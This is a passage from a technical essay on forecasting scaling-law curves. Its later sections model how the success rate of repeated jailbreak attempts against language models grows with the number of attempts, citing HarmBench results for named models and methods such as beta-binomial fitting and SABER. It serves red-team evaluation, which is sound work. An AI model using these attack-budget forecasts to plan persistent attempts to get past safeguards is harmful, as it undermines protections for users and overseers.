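y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ [1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i)]^(−c_i·f_i).

The product runs over n breaks, which separate n + 1 nearly straight segments on a log-log plot. The constant a is the value that y approaches as x grows. Break i lies at x = d_i. Well below d_i, its factor in the product is close to 1. Well above d_i, the factor is close to (x/d_i)^(−c_i), which adds c_i to the exponent. A smaller f_i makes the break sharper. The crossover above has this form, with a single break at d = 316, an exponent that changes by −0.8, and f = 1.25.

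This formula can describe curves that a plain power law can't, including ones that rise for a while before falling again. Caballero and colleagues tested it on a public benchmark by fitting it to smaller scales and predicting larger ones. It gave the best forecasts for 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the best of four simpler formulas. These forecasts are stronger evidence than a close fit to the measured points would be, because, as they note, the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough segments. Each break between segments adds three parameters, so the formula needs more data.

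No formula can locate a sharp break that lies well beyond the measurements. Suppose a break at x = d has f = 0.1 and raises the exponent by 2. It changes y by only 0.02% at x = d/2, but reduces y to a quarter of what the earlier segment would predict at x = 2d and to a hundredth at x = 10d. Measurements that stop at d/2 would look almost the same if the break were farther away or absent. A smooth break is easier to detect in advance. In the crossover example, the curve departs from a straight line by 1.1% between x = 1 and x = 10, well before the break at x = 316, although few experiments are precise enough to measure that.

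More repetitions at small scales cannot replace measurements near a break, where the curve's exponent changes. Caballero and colleagues showed this with a small model that learned to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size. The exponent rose suddenly at about 415 examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only if the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. They then simulated the curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many runs, and still needed data up to about 415 examples.

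### Good fits with different forecasts

The forecasts so far went wrong because the curve changed beyond the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) asked how much forecasts can differ when the formula and the data stay the same and only the fitted parameters change. They call this the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well.

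They fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla formula to four scaling ladders, which are sets of models trained at increasing scales.

| Ladder | Runs fitted | Training compute (FLOPs) | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on the DCLM data set | 149 | 1.05 × 10^18 to 3.83 × 10^22 | 36,000 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 | 1,700 |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 | 500 |
| Delphi | 81 | 3.28 × 10^18 to 3.64 × 10^20 | 110 |

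For each ladder, they first ran the standard direct fit from a grid of 5^5 = 3,125 starting points, close to the 4,500 that Hoffmann and colleagues used. They recorded its fitting loss, the average Huber loss that the optimiser is set to minimise. They then searched for other parameter values with the same or a lower fitting loss. From these, they kept the two fits that predicted the highest and lowest loss for a model with 300 times the ladder's largest compute, trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

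The two extreme fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. All four ladders cover more than a hundredfold range of compute, so a long range did not prevent this divergence.

The disagreement about loss is much smaller, because loss curves are flat at large scales. If the local exponent is 0.03, a factor of 14 in compute changes the loss by about 8%, and a factor of 146 changes it by about 16%. But a developer who wants to know when its models will reach a certain loss needs to know how much compute that will take.

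### Poor optimisation or ambiguous data

These spreads have two possible causes. The optimiser may have stopped at a mediocre fit that many others can match, which better optimisation would fix. Or the data may be ambiguous, so that even fits very close to the best possible one differ, and better optimisation would not fix that.

To measure how good the standard fits were, Mlodozeniec and Frei needed to know the lowest possible fitting loss. Local optimisers can't provide this, since they only report the best fit they happened to find. The new method is a branch-and-bound search, which rules out whole regions of parameter values at once:

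1. Rewrite each term A·x^(−α) as C·r^s, where C is the size of the term at the smallest measured scale, r = e^(−α), and s is the logarithm of x divided by that smallest scale. Since s is never negative, raising E, C or r can only raise the prediction for a measured run.
2. Take a box of parameter values, meaning a range for each parameter. The lowest values in the box give the lowest prediction for every run, and the highest values give the highest.
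3. Compare these limits with the data. If every prediction in the box for some run lies between 2.3 and 2.4 and the measured loss was 2.5, every fit in the box misses that run by at least 4%. Combining such unavoidable errors over all runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.
4. Discard the box if this bound is worse than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, split the box in two and repeat.
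5. Stop when the best fit is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes.

The search guarantees that no fit within its parameter ranges is better than the one it returns by more than the tolerance. A similar search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all fits within a tolerance of the best one.

The standard fits had fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the minimum. The fitting loss is close to an average of absolute errors, which corresponds to assuming that errors follow a Laplace distribution. Under that assumption, a 95% interval based on 81 to 149 independent runs would include fits up to roughly 1% to 3% above the minimum. A fit 2% above the minimum is therefore reasonable, but the data are strong evidence against one 180% above it. For at least one ladder, then, the spread includes many fits that a better optimiser would have excluded.

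A finer grid usually narrowed the spread, but not always. For Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125. Nobody has worked out how much of the spread would remain for the real ladders after perfect optimisation. Guaranteed limits on the forecasts of a five-parameter formula required too much computation at such small tolerances, so Mlodozeniec and Frei found the extreme fits by local search. The full range of forecasts at each fitting loss may therefore be wider than the range they found.

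A test isolated the effect of ambiguity by using artificial data and a simpler formula, E + A·C^(−α), where C is compute. The data were ten points between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOPs, with 2% noise, from a curve whose exponent changes from 0.474 to 0.331 at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPs. Two fits had fitting losses within 0.12% of each other, and a search showed that both were within 1% of the optimum. Yet at 300 times the largest measured compute, they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss, a gap that poor optimisation can't explain.

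The example proves that such ambiguity is possible, but not that it is common, because Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the curve so that several different fits would do well. The fitted formula was also wrong for these data, because it includes a floor that the artificial curve lacks, and in the fits this floor imitates the curve's change in exponent. At 3 × 10^23 FLOPs, all fits within 1% of the optimum predict a loss between 0.120 and 0.239, whereas the curve that generated the data gives about 0.045.

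Within the measured range, the fit with the lowest loss had an average error of about 6%, well above the 2% noise. An analyst who had repeated some runs would have known the size of the noise and could have seen that it was too small to explain the error.

One of the four real ladders, a set of open models called Delphi from the Marin project, also produced a very accurate forecast. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the models, the team published a forecast of its largest model's final loss before training that model with 10^23 FLOPs. The forecast used runs with at most a 300th of that compute and was within 0.2% of the actual value.

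This is consistent with the wide spread for the same ladder, because the spread shows how far apart the forecasts of acceptable fits can be, not how wrong a typical forecast is. Marin also had an easier problem, because it forecast only models built by its own recipe, which fixes the model size and amount of data for each compute budget. A curve with one variable is less ambiguous than a formula that covers every combination of size and data. The forecasts still depend on the largest runs in the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about a later stage of training, lets readers remove those runs one scale at a time. As they are removed, the predictions for models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs get worse, and then the fit collapses.

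### What a confidence interval leaves out

Most methods for extrapolating scaling laws return a single curve with no uncertainty range, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out. When analysts do give an interval, they usually assume that the formula is correct.

For a straight line on a log-log plot, the standard error of the forecast is

s·√(1/n + (u* − ū)²/S),

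where s is the typical scatter around the line, n is the number of points, u* is the logarithm of the target scale, ū is the average logarithm of the measured scales, and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. The interval widens with distance from the data on a log scale. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with simulated runs, and notes that the band it draws depends on a fixed floor and on the power law being right. If the analyst also has to estimate the floor, the uncertainty grows further.

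Such an interval may mean little, as the crossover example shows. Suppose an analyst measures that curve at ten points, evenly spaced on a log scale from x = 1 to x = 10, with 1% noise. The 95% interval at x = 100,000 then extends about 10% on either side of the forecast, but the true value is more than 70 times the forecast. More data from the same range would narrow the interval without bringing it closer to the true value.

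The bootstrap has the same weakness. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, warn that resampling the runs and refitting shows only how much the fit varies. It misses the systematic error from a wrong formula and the random variation of the new run. In one experiment, they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, reusing the same examples many times, which the Chinchilla formula was not designed for. They fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute and predicted the tenth that used the most. The predictions were typically off by about a third. Yet when they refitted to 200 resampled data sets, the average error in the logarithm of the loss stayed between 0.328 and 0.334 for 95% of them.

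For language models, the choice of formula makes a smaller but noticeable difference. The Chinchilla formula fits Farseer, a public collection of more than 400 training runs, with an average error of about 0.9%. When Bryant and Liu held out the tenth of the runs that used the most compute, the error on those runs was 2.2%. *Skaling* (2026) tested a different formula on 112 high-compute Farseer runs and found an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's. These tests cover fairly short extrapolations. In another of Bryant and Liu's tests, the seven largest Farseer models used only 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit.

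In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi simulated data resembling the losses of the Pythia models, fitted a scaling law by least squares, and checked the usual 95% intervals at scales beyond the fitted range. The intervals contained the true results only 61% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from counting coverage jointly over the held-out scales, since several correct 95% intervals will all hold at once somewhat less than 95% of the time.

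Bryant and Liu propose conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from the errors of past predictions instead of from a formula for the noise. In the same simulation, intervals with a target coverage of 90% achieved 89.7%. Their version for extrapolation sorts the runs by compute, fits the 40% that used the least, and records the errors in predicting all the larger runs. It then moves the dividing line up by 5 percentage points and repeats until the line passes 85%. To get a 90% interval, they drop the top and bottom 5% of the errors and apply the remaining range to the new forecast. Because the errors come from real extrapolations, they include some of the error caused by a wrong formula.

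Conformal prediction guarantees its coverage only if the new case is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that it could just as well have been one of them. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the method does not control errors outside the range of the data used to set the interval. A forecast for a much larger model is outside that range by design. In Bryant and Liu's version, the interval has the same percentage width for every target, however distant. If the runs are spread evenly on a log scale over a factor of 500 in compute, the longest test extrapolates by a factor of about 40, and most are much shorter. An interval from those tests gives little information about the likely error of a forecast at 300 times the compute of the largest run. To calibrate an interval directly for that forecast, an analyst would need at least 19 past errors at about that distance,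 and the Delphi forecast supplies only one.

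## Why average attack success can follow a power law

When several formulas fit the same data, knowing the mechanism behind the data can help an analyst choose between them. In the simplest case, repeated attempts to get past a model's safeguards are independent, and each succeeds with probability p on a given prompt. The chance that all k attempts fail is then (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Yet researchers have reported that the average failure rate over many prompts falls as a power law. This can happen because prompts differ in difficulty, and the hardest ones account for more and more of the average as k grows.

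### How exponentials average to a power law

Let f(p) be the density of per-prompt success rates in a large population of prompts. After k attempts,

average failure = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is almost 0 when p is well above 1/k and almost 1 when p is well below it. With k = 1,000, the probability that all attempts fail is 0.00004 if p = 0.01 and 0.90 if p = 0.0001. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of prompts whose per-attempt success rate p is below 1/k.

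Now suppose that near zero the density is C·p^(b−1), for some b > 0. The share of prompts with a rate below 1/k is then (C/b)·k^(−b), which is already a power law. Substituting u = kp gives the exact constant:

∫ e^(−kp)·C·p^(b−1) dp = C·k^(−b) ∫ e^(−u)·u^(b−1) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Only the density near zero matters when k is large. As *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, it makes almost no difference there whether a problem has a success rate of 25% or 75%.

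The same result follows from looking at the unbroken prompts, meaning those on which every attempt so far has failed. *More Bang for the Buck* describes how this group changes. After k attempts, each prompt's weight in the group is proportional to (1 − p)^k, so the group consists more and more of hard prompts. The local exponent of average failure is approximately

k × (average success rate of the unbroken prompts).

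If all prompts were equally hard, the average success rate of the unbroken prompts would stay the same and the local exponent would grow in proportion to k, as it does for any exponential. For a power law, that average must fall as b/k, halving whenever the number of attempts doubles.

### Uniform and beta-distributed rates

If success rates are uniform between 0 and 1, then f(p) = 1 and the integral is exactly

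1/(k + 1),

which approaches a power law with an exponent of 1.

A beta distribution is more flexible. Its density is proportional to p^(b−1)·(1 − p)^(c−1), where b controls the shape near 0 and c the shape near 1. Each failed attempt multiplies a prompt's weight by 1 − p, so after j failures the unbroken prompts follow another beta distribution, with c + j in place of c. Their average success rate is b/(b + c + j). Average failure after k attempts is the product of the failure rates in each round:

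∏ [1 − b/(b + c + j)], for j = 0 to k − 1.

With b = c = 1, the beta distribution is uniform, and the product is ½ · ⅔ · ¾ · … = 1/(k + 1), as before. For large k, the product approaches [Γ(b + c)/Γ(c)]·k^(−b), so b sets the exponent and c affects only the constant factor.

The table compares three populations. In the last one, b = 0.5 and c = 1, so the share of prompts with a rate below x is √x.

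| Attempts k | Failure if every rate is 0.5 | Failure with uniform rates | Failure with beta rates (b = 0.5, c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^−31 | 0.0099 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10^−302 | 0.0010 | 0.028 |

The first two populations have the same average single-attempt success rate, but their failure rates at 100 attempts differ by a factor of about 10^28. A single-attempt success rate therefore gives very little information about the failure rate after many attempts.

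A small change in the distribution of success rates near zero can also break the power law. If uniform rates start at 0.001 instead of 0, which removes the hardest 0.1% of prompts, average failure becomes 0.999^k/(k + 1). This is 0.0090 instead of 0.0099 at 100 attempts, and 4.5 × 10^−9 instead of 10^−4 at 10,000. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that average failure falls faster than any power of k if the density vanishes fast enough as p approaches zero, for example as e^(−1/p), even if the density is positive at every p above zero.

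### The two theorems and the data

Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general connection between the two curves in two theorems. If the density of success rates behaves like C·p^(b−1) near zero, then −log(ASR@k) approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b). Conversely, if −log(ASR@k) approaches A·k^(−b), then the density must behave like [A/Γ(b)]·p^(b−1) near zero, provided that no share of the prompts has a success rate of exactly zero and that the density is well behaved.

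They take "well behaved" to include continuity at zero, which is too strict because the density grows without limit as p approaches zero when b is below 1, and all their measured exponents are below 1. The converse holds without continuity at zero if it is stated in terms of the share of prompts with rates below x, which must be proportional to x^b for small x. Singh and Singh (2026) define the tail this way in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*.

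Schaeffer and colleagues applied the theory to two existing data sets. One contained attempts by seven Pythia models at 128 competition mathematics problems from MATH. The other contained attempts to get seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to comply with 159 harmful requests from the safety benchmark HarmBench. On each problem or request, −log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected. The averages followed power laws for every model except one. The exponents ranged from 0.19 to 0.37 on the mathematics problems and from 0.26 to 0.49 on the harmful requests.

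Exponents this small mean slow progress for an attacker. Halving −log(ASR@k) takes about 6 times as many attempts for GPT-4o (exponent 0.395) and 15 times as many for Gemini 1.5 Pro (exponent 0.256). Because exponents differ between models, which model looks safer can also depend on the number of attempts. By the fitted formulas, a single attempt succeeds on 2.6% of requests for GPT-4o Mini and 3.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but at 10,000 attempts the success rates are 96% and 82%.

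The distributions of per-prompt success rates had the tail near zero that the theory requires. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted them with the Kumaraswamy distribution, which resembles the beta distribution and also has a density proportional to a power of p near zero. They had to add a parameter for the highest rate because even the easiest prompts often had success rates of only 0.01 or 0.1. These fits support the explanation, but 10,000 attempts are too few to show the distribution's shape at rates far below 1 in 10,000. A good fit also doesn't rule out a log-normal distribution, as with other heavy-tailed data.

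The harmful-request data are also weaker than the mathematics data, which contained 10,000 independent attempts per problem. The experimenters made attempts at each harmful request in batches of 60 and stopped once one had succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that these attempts were not fully independent, though they consider the effect minor. Stopping early also leaves only a rough estimate of the success rate for each easy request.

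Meta's Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its average failure fell faster than any power law. Every request had at least one successful attempt within the limit of 10,000, so no group of very hard requests slowed the decline.

None of this explains why success rates should have a power-law tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons. Benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and researchers are more likely to publish and follow up a neat power law than an irregular curve. If so, the power law may depend as much on how people choose prompts and results as on the models. Similarly, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives an exponent that depends only on how common very hard inputs are, using a simplified mathematical model of learning.

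### Why a finite set of prompts ends in an exponential

The theorems describe an infinite population in which there is always a harder prompt. A real test set has a hardest prompt. Take three prompts with success rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005:

| Attempts k | Average failure | Local exponent | Share of the failure from the hardest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 61% |
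| 100 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 5.0 | 100% |

The first prompt contributes almost nothing to average failure after 10 attempts, and the second contributes almost nothing after 100. Beyond 100 attempts, average failure is close to 0.995^k/3, which decays exponentially.

Even with only these three prompts, the average is fairly close to a power law up to 100 attempts. On a log-log plot of −log(ASR@k), the quantity researchers usually fit, the average slope is 0.37 between 1 and 10 attempts and 0.50 between 10 and 100. But extending a straight line through the average failure rates at 10 and 100 attempts would give a forecast of 8% failure at 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.2%, so the forecast makes the model look safer than it is.

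For any finite set of prompts with success rates above zero, average failure eventually falls exponentially in k. If the set has P prompts and the single hardest one has a success rate of p_min, average failure approaches (1 − p_min)^k/P. The unbroken prompts can't become harder on average than the hardest prompt, so the local exponent starts to grow in proportion to k.

This happens at the latest when average failure is about 1/P, because only about one prompt is then still unbroken. For 159 prompts, 1/P is 0.6%. The formula for GPT-4o gives a failure rate of 9% at 10,000 attempts, or about 14 unbroken prompts, so the experiment stopped well before that point. If the power law continued, reaching 0.6% would take about ten million attempts. Llama 3 8B may therefore differ from the other models only because it reached the end of its power law, if it had one, before the experiment ended.

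A curve can also begin its final exponential decline much earlier. Singh and Singh examined 10,000 attempts by a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at each of 127 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The model solved one problem in only 13 of the 10,000 attempts, and every other problem in more than 20%. By 100 attempts, nearly all the remaining failure comes from that one problem, so the curve reflects the model's success rate on it. Average failure is about 0.7% at 100 attempts and 0.2% at 1,000.

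Prompts with a success rate of exactly zero have the opposite effect, because they put a floor under average failure. If no attempt can ever succeed on 5% of prompts, average failure levels off at 5%. No finite number of failed attempts can distinguish a rate of zero from a very small one. On 87 of 140 programming problems, the same model failed all 10,000 attempts. If its success rate on all 87 is zero, average failure can never fall below 62%, but if the rates are small but positive, it will eventually fall toward zero.

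Testing more prompts does not always reveal how the curve will end. Singh and Singh constructed a finite set of success rates that produces exactly the same distribution of successes in 64 attempts as uniform rates do, so even an unlimited number of prompts with 64 attempts each could not distinguish the two. The average probability that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1) for both populations up to k = 64. For larger k, uniform rates give a power law, while the finite set eventually gives an exponential.

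### Log-normal rates and drifting exponents

Log-normal success rates arise when an attempt has to get past several independent obstacles, because the probabilities multiply. A log-normal density falls faster than any power of p as p approaches zero, so the exponent of the average failure rate drifts even in an infinite population.

Suppose the median success rate is 1% and the logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of 2.

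| Attempts k | Average failure | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41% | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 1.1% | 1.2 |

At large k, the local exponent grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of k. This is much slower than its growth at the end of a finite prompt set, so it is easy to miss in a short range of measurements. Extending the slope at 100 attempts as a straight line would forecast a 6% failure rate at 10,000 attempts, which is more than five times too high. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured an upward drift of this kind in attack-success curves and attributed the exponential shape at the end of the curves to the limited number of prompts.

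### The law of practice

Psychologists had a similar debate about how people learn. People get faster at a task as they practice, with large gains at first and smaller ones later. Many studies found that average response time followed a power law, which became known as the law of practice, but in 2000 Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort reported that individual learners' curves were exponential.

The two findings are compatible because averaging many exponential curves can produce an approximate power law, as it did in simulations by R. B. Anderson cited in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*. *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) calls the earlier power law an artifact of averaging over participants. For individuals, in a clear majority of the types of experiment it covers, the evidence favoured a delayed exponential, in which the improvement starts slowly, over a plain exponential.

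The psychologists wanted to know how one person learns, so the average curve misled them. In AI safety, the average is useful for estimating what share of a set of requests an attacker could get through, but it does not show how well a model protects against one particular request. If success rates per attempt are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after 100 attempts is about 1%. But the model still has a 90% chance of withstanding all 100 attempts at a request with a success rate of 0.001, and only about a 1 in 40,000 chance if the rate is 0.1.

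### What the exponent describes

The exponent depends on the distribution of success rates near zero. Those rates depend not only on the model but also on the set of prompts, the method of attack and the judge (the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success). Singh and Singh note that changing even the limit on answer length, or the program that scores the answers, changes the success rate being measured.

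A modest change in the prompts can halve the exponent even when the model stays the same. Suppose 90% of the prompts have uniformly distributed success rates and the other 10% have rates drawn from the beta distribution in the earlier table, with b = 0.5. The two groups contribute equally to average failure at about 100 attempts. Beyond that, the smaller group contributes more, and the exponent falls from nearly 1 toward 0.5.

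A stronger attack that doubles every small success rate reduces average failure by a factor of 2^b without changing the exponent. If the attack instead raises success rates on the hardest prompts by a larger factor than on the others, the exponent can increase.

Errors by the judge can have a similar effect. If the judge misses half of all successes at random, the success rates halve but the exponent does not change. False alarms are more serious. Suppose the judge wrongly counts one failed attempt in a thousand as a success, independently each time. Every prompt then has an apparent success rate of at least 0.001, and the average failure rate is multiplied by 0.999^k. After a few thousand attempts the curve falls exponentially, even if the true curve is a perfect power law or no attempt can succeed on some prompts.

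A difference between two models' exponents is therefore evidence about the models only if the prompts, attack and judge were the same. Researchers often compare attack success rates without meeting such conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements with low validity.

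## Predicting attack success at larger attempt budgets

Measuring ASR@1000 directly on 159 harmful requests takes 159,000 attempts. An evaluator who can make only 100 attempts per request has to forecast ASR@1000, and the forecast depends mostly on requests with success rates near zero. A hundred attempts give little information about those requests.

For k up to the number of attempts made, no forecast is necessary. Suppose an attack succeeded s times in n attempts on one prompt. Among all possible selections of k of those attempts, the share that include at least one success is

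1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The average over prompts is an unbiased estimate of ASR@k. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, the formula gives 2% for k = 1, 19% for k = 10 and 75% for k = 50. It can't give a value for k = 1,000, because nobody can select 1,000 attempts out of 100.

A simple way to extrapolate to k attempts is to treat the observed success rate s/n as the true rate and calculate 1 − (1 − s/n)^k. This plug-in forecast is too low on average, mainly because it gives every prompt with no observed successes a 0% chance of success. If every prompt has a true success rate of 0.001 per attempt, about 90% of prompts will show no success in 100 attempts. The plug-in forecast for 1,000 attempts, averaged across prompts, is then about 10%, while the true value is 63%.

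### Why a line through the curve goes wrong

The most common method is to calculate ASR@k for every k up to n, fit a straight line on logarithmic axes and extend it. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues explain why this often fails.

The points all come from the same attempts, and for a single prompt the estimates at every k depend on the same number of successes, s. If chance had produced 3 successes in the example above instead of 2, all three estimates would have risen, to 3%, 27% and 88%. Such points form a smooth curve even when the whole curve is wrong, as do the points on a cumulative plot of a heavy-tailed distribution.

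The points also differ greatly in precision, but ordinary least squares gives them equal weight. For 159 prompts with a success rate of 0.01 and 100 attempts on each, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.08 percentage points for ASR@1 and 3.8 percentage points for ASR@100. After the two logarithms that researchers usually take, the error at k = 100 is still about eight times the error at k = 1.

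Small values of k may not show the final slope either, even if the data contain no noise. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a beta distribution with b = 0.54 and c = 16.16 to the success rates of one attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With these values, −log(ASR@k) has an average slope of 0.37 between 1 and 10 attempts. A line through those two points forecasts an ASR@1000 of 77%, but the distribution implies 89%.

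Kazdan and colleagues' comparison makes regression look worse than it has to. They fitted a line to the logarithm of pass@k itself, which let many of their regression forecasts exceed 100%, and they capped those forecasts at 100%. The usual formula, −log(ASR@k) ≈ a·k^(−b), can't exceed 100%. Feng and colleagues tested the usual formula and found it less accurate than their preferred method, which also starts from a beta distribution.

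### The beta-binomial method

Kazdan and colleagues fit a model to the success counts instead of the curve:

1. Make n_i attempts on prompt i and count the successes, s_i. The number of attempts can differ between prompts.
2. Assume that the per-prompt success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters b and c. The probability of s_i successes is then C(n_i, s_i)·B(s_i + b, n_i − s_i + c)/B(b, c), where B(b, c) is the integral of p^(b−1)·(1 − p)^(c−1) from 0 to 1.
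3. Multiply these probabilities over all prompts, and find the b and c that make the product as large as possible.
4. Forecast ASR@k as 1 − B(b, c + k)/B(b, c).

The ratio in the last step is the average failure rate of a beta population, which falls as k^(−b) for large k. Estimating how success rates vary across prompts requires two or more attempts on at least some prompts, because the counts from one attempt each determine only the average success rate, b/(b + c).

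If a prompt has no successes in n attempts, the model lowers its estimated success rate, but not to zero. With b = 0.5 and c = 1, for example, a prompt with no successes in 100 attempts has an expected success rate of about 0.5%. The model predicts that 68% of such prompts will have at least one success by the thousandth attempt, whereas the plug-in forecast is 0%.

### Giving the hardest prompts more attempts

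Giving every prompt the same number of attempts wastes effort on easy prompts. Kazdan and colleagues instead choose the next prompt to attempt by fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. Because this choice depends only on past results, it doesn't bias the likelihood, and the same formula still applies.

They support the rule with a calculation for the plug-in estimate. To minimise its variance when there are many attempts, the number of attempts on a prompt with success rate p should be proportional to

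√(p·(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

For k = 1,000, a prompt with a rate of 0.0005 should get about 29 times as many attempts as one with a rate of 0.005, and a prompt with a rate of 0.1 should get practically none. The calculation requires knowing the rates in advance, and Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that it also applies to the beta-binomial forecast. In their simulations, the rule helped most when there were a few very hard problems and many easy ones. It made little difference when most problems were hard, because there were few easy problems to take attempts from. This may usually be the case for a well-protected model. On real data, they could not separate the benefit of the rule from that of the beta-binomial fit.

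### Backtests of the beta-binomial forecast

Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on programming problems, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Each set had between 100 and 200 prompts, with 10,000 recorded attempts per prompt. They fitted the method to roughly 1 to 100 attempts per prompt and compared its forecasts with the measured pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000. The beta-binomial forecasts were the closest. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the observed rates into bins before fitting a distribution, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was more than ten times smaller than its competitors', so its typical error was more than three times smaller.

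The clearest figures come from a simulation with 64 problems, uniformly distributed success rates and 256 attempts in total. With equal attempts per problem, the typical error in pass@1000 was about 0.4 percentage points for the beta model and 17 for the binned method. With the hardest-first rule, the errors were about 0.2 and 5 points. The beta model was correct by construction, because a uniform distribution is a beta distribution. The average failure rate after 1,000 attempts is only 0.1%, so an error of 0.4 points is small relative to the success rate but four times the failure rate.

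Singh and Singh ran a harder test on four sets of recorded attempts by Llama 3 models. To remove the noise from having few problems, they calculated the counts that an unlimited number of similar problems would produce. They then fitted the beta-binomial model to 64 attempts per problem. Separately, they calculated every failure rate at 1,000 attempts that is consistent with the exact counts from 16 attempts, without assuming a particular distribution of success rates.

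| Problems and model | Failure at 1,000 attempts, from all 10,000 | Beta-binomial forecast from 64 attempts | Range consistent with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 6.6% | 8.7% | 0.09% to 17% |
| MATH, 70B | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0.003% to 7.6% |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.21% | 0.001% | 0.21% to 0.48% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 68% | 72% | 50% to 78% |

Three of the forecasts are fairly close, but the forecast for GSM8K is too low by a factor of about 200. A beta distribution that fits the easy problems puts almost no probability on success rates near zero, so it misses the one very hard problem that accounts for nearly all the remaining failure. An evaluator who relied on a similar forecast for attacks would conclude that they succeed on practically every request, when one request takes many more attempts.

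The ranges in the last column show how much a forecast from 16 attempts depends on the beta assumption. With 64 attempts, the ranges for the two MATH sets shrink to about 3% of their value, and the other two shrink almost to a point. But these narrower ranges require knowing the exact share of problems with each count. Singh and Singh needed far more than the usual 16 digits of precision to calculate them, and no real evaluation can measure shares that exactly. They also give a conservative 95% interval that is valid for a finite number of problems and any distribution. For the 8B model on MATH with 16 attempts per problem, it typically runs from practically zero to 42% failure.

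A more flexible distribution might catch outliers like the one in GSM8K. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of up to four beta distributions, choosing the number with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Their data had 80 attempts per problem for 104 combinations of model and benchmark, all on reasoning tasks. From 10 attempts per problem, they forecast the average of pass@1 to pass@60 with a typical error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the plug-in method. With only 5 attempts per question on the largest benchmark, which has 3,600 questions, the criterion always selected a single beta distribution, but so few attempts could hardly have revealed a more complicated shape. Once the number of attempts reached the target k, the direct estimate was more accurate than the mixture, and they recommend using it in that case.

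They also calculated 95% intervals for 20 models on a set of 30 mathematics problems. The intervals calculated from 5 attempts per problem all contained the value measured from 80 attempts, but they were 25 to 30 points wide. They were that wide partly because they allow for a different choice of problems. The measured values came from the same 30 problems, so the intervals were more likely to contain them than values measured on new problems.

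A single beta distribution has also fit attack data poorly. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports two groups of requests, those where nearly every attempt succeeded and those where attempts rarely did. It gives no forecast beyond 100 attempts because the fitted curve missed even the measured points. The study fitted the distribution by matching its moments instead of maximising the likelihood, so a better fit may have been possible.

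### Anchoring the forecast to a measured value

Feng and colleagues, who call their method SABER, use the beta-binomial fit only to estimate the exponent b. For large k, average failure is about A·k^(−b). The same holds at n, the number of attempts measured on every prompt, so dividing one by the other removes the constant A:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/k)^b.

The forecast therefore starts from the measured ASR@n, and an error in c no longer affects it much. In one of their cases, ASR@100 is about 63.4% and b is 0.16. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the failure rate of 36.6% by 10^(−0.16) = 0.69, which predicts a failure rate of 25.3% and an ASR@1000 of about 75%. The measured ASR@1000 was 75.2%.

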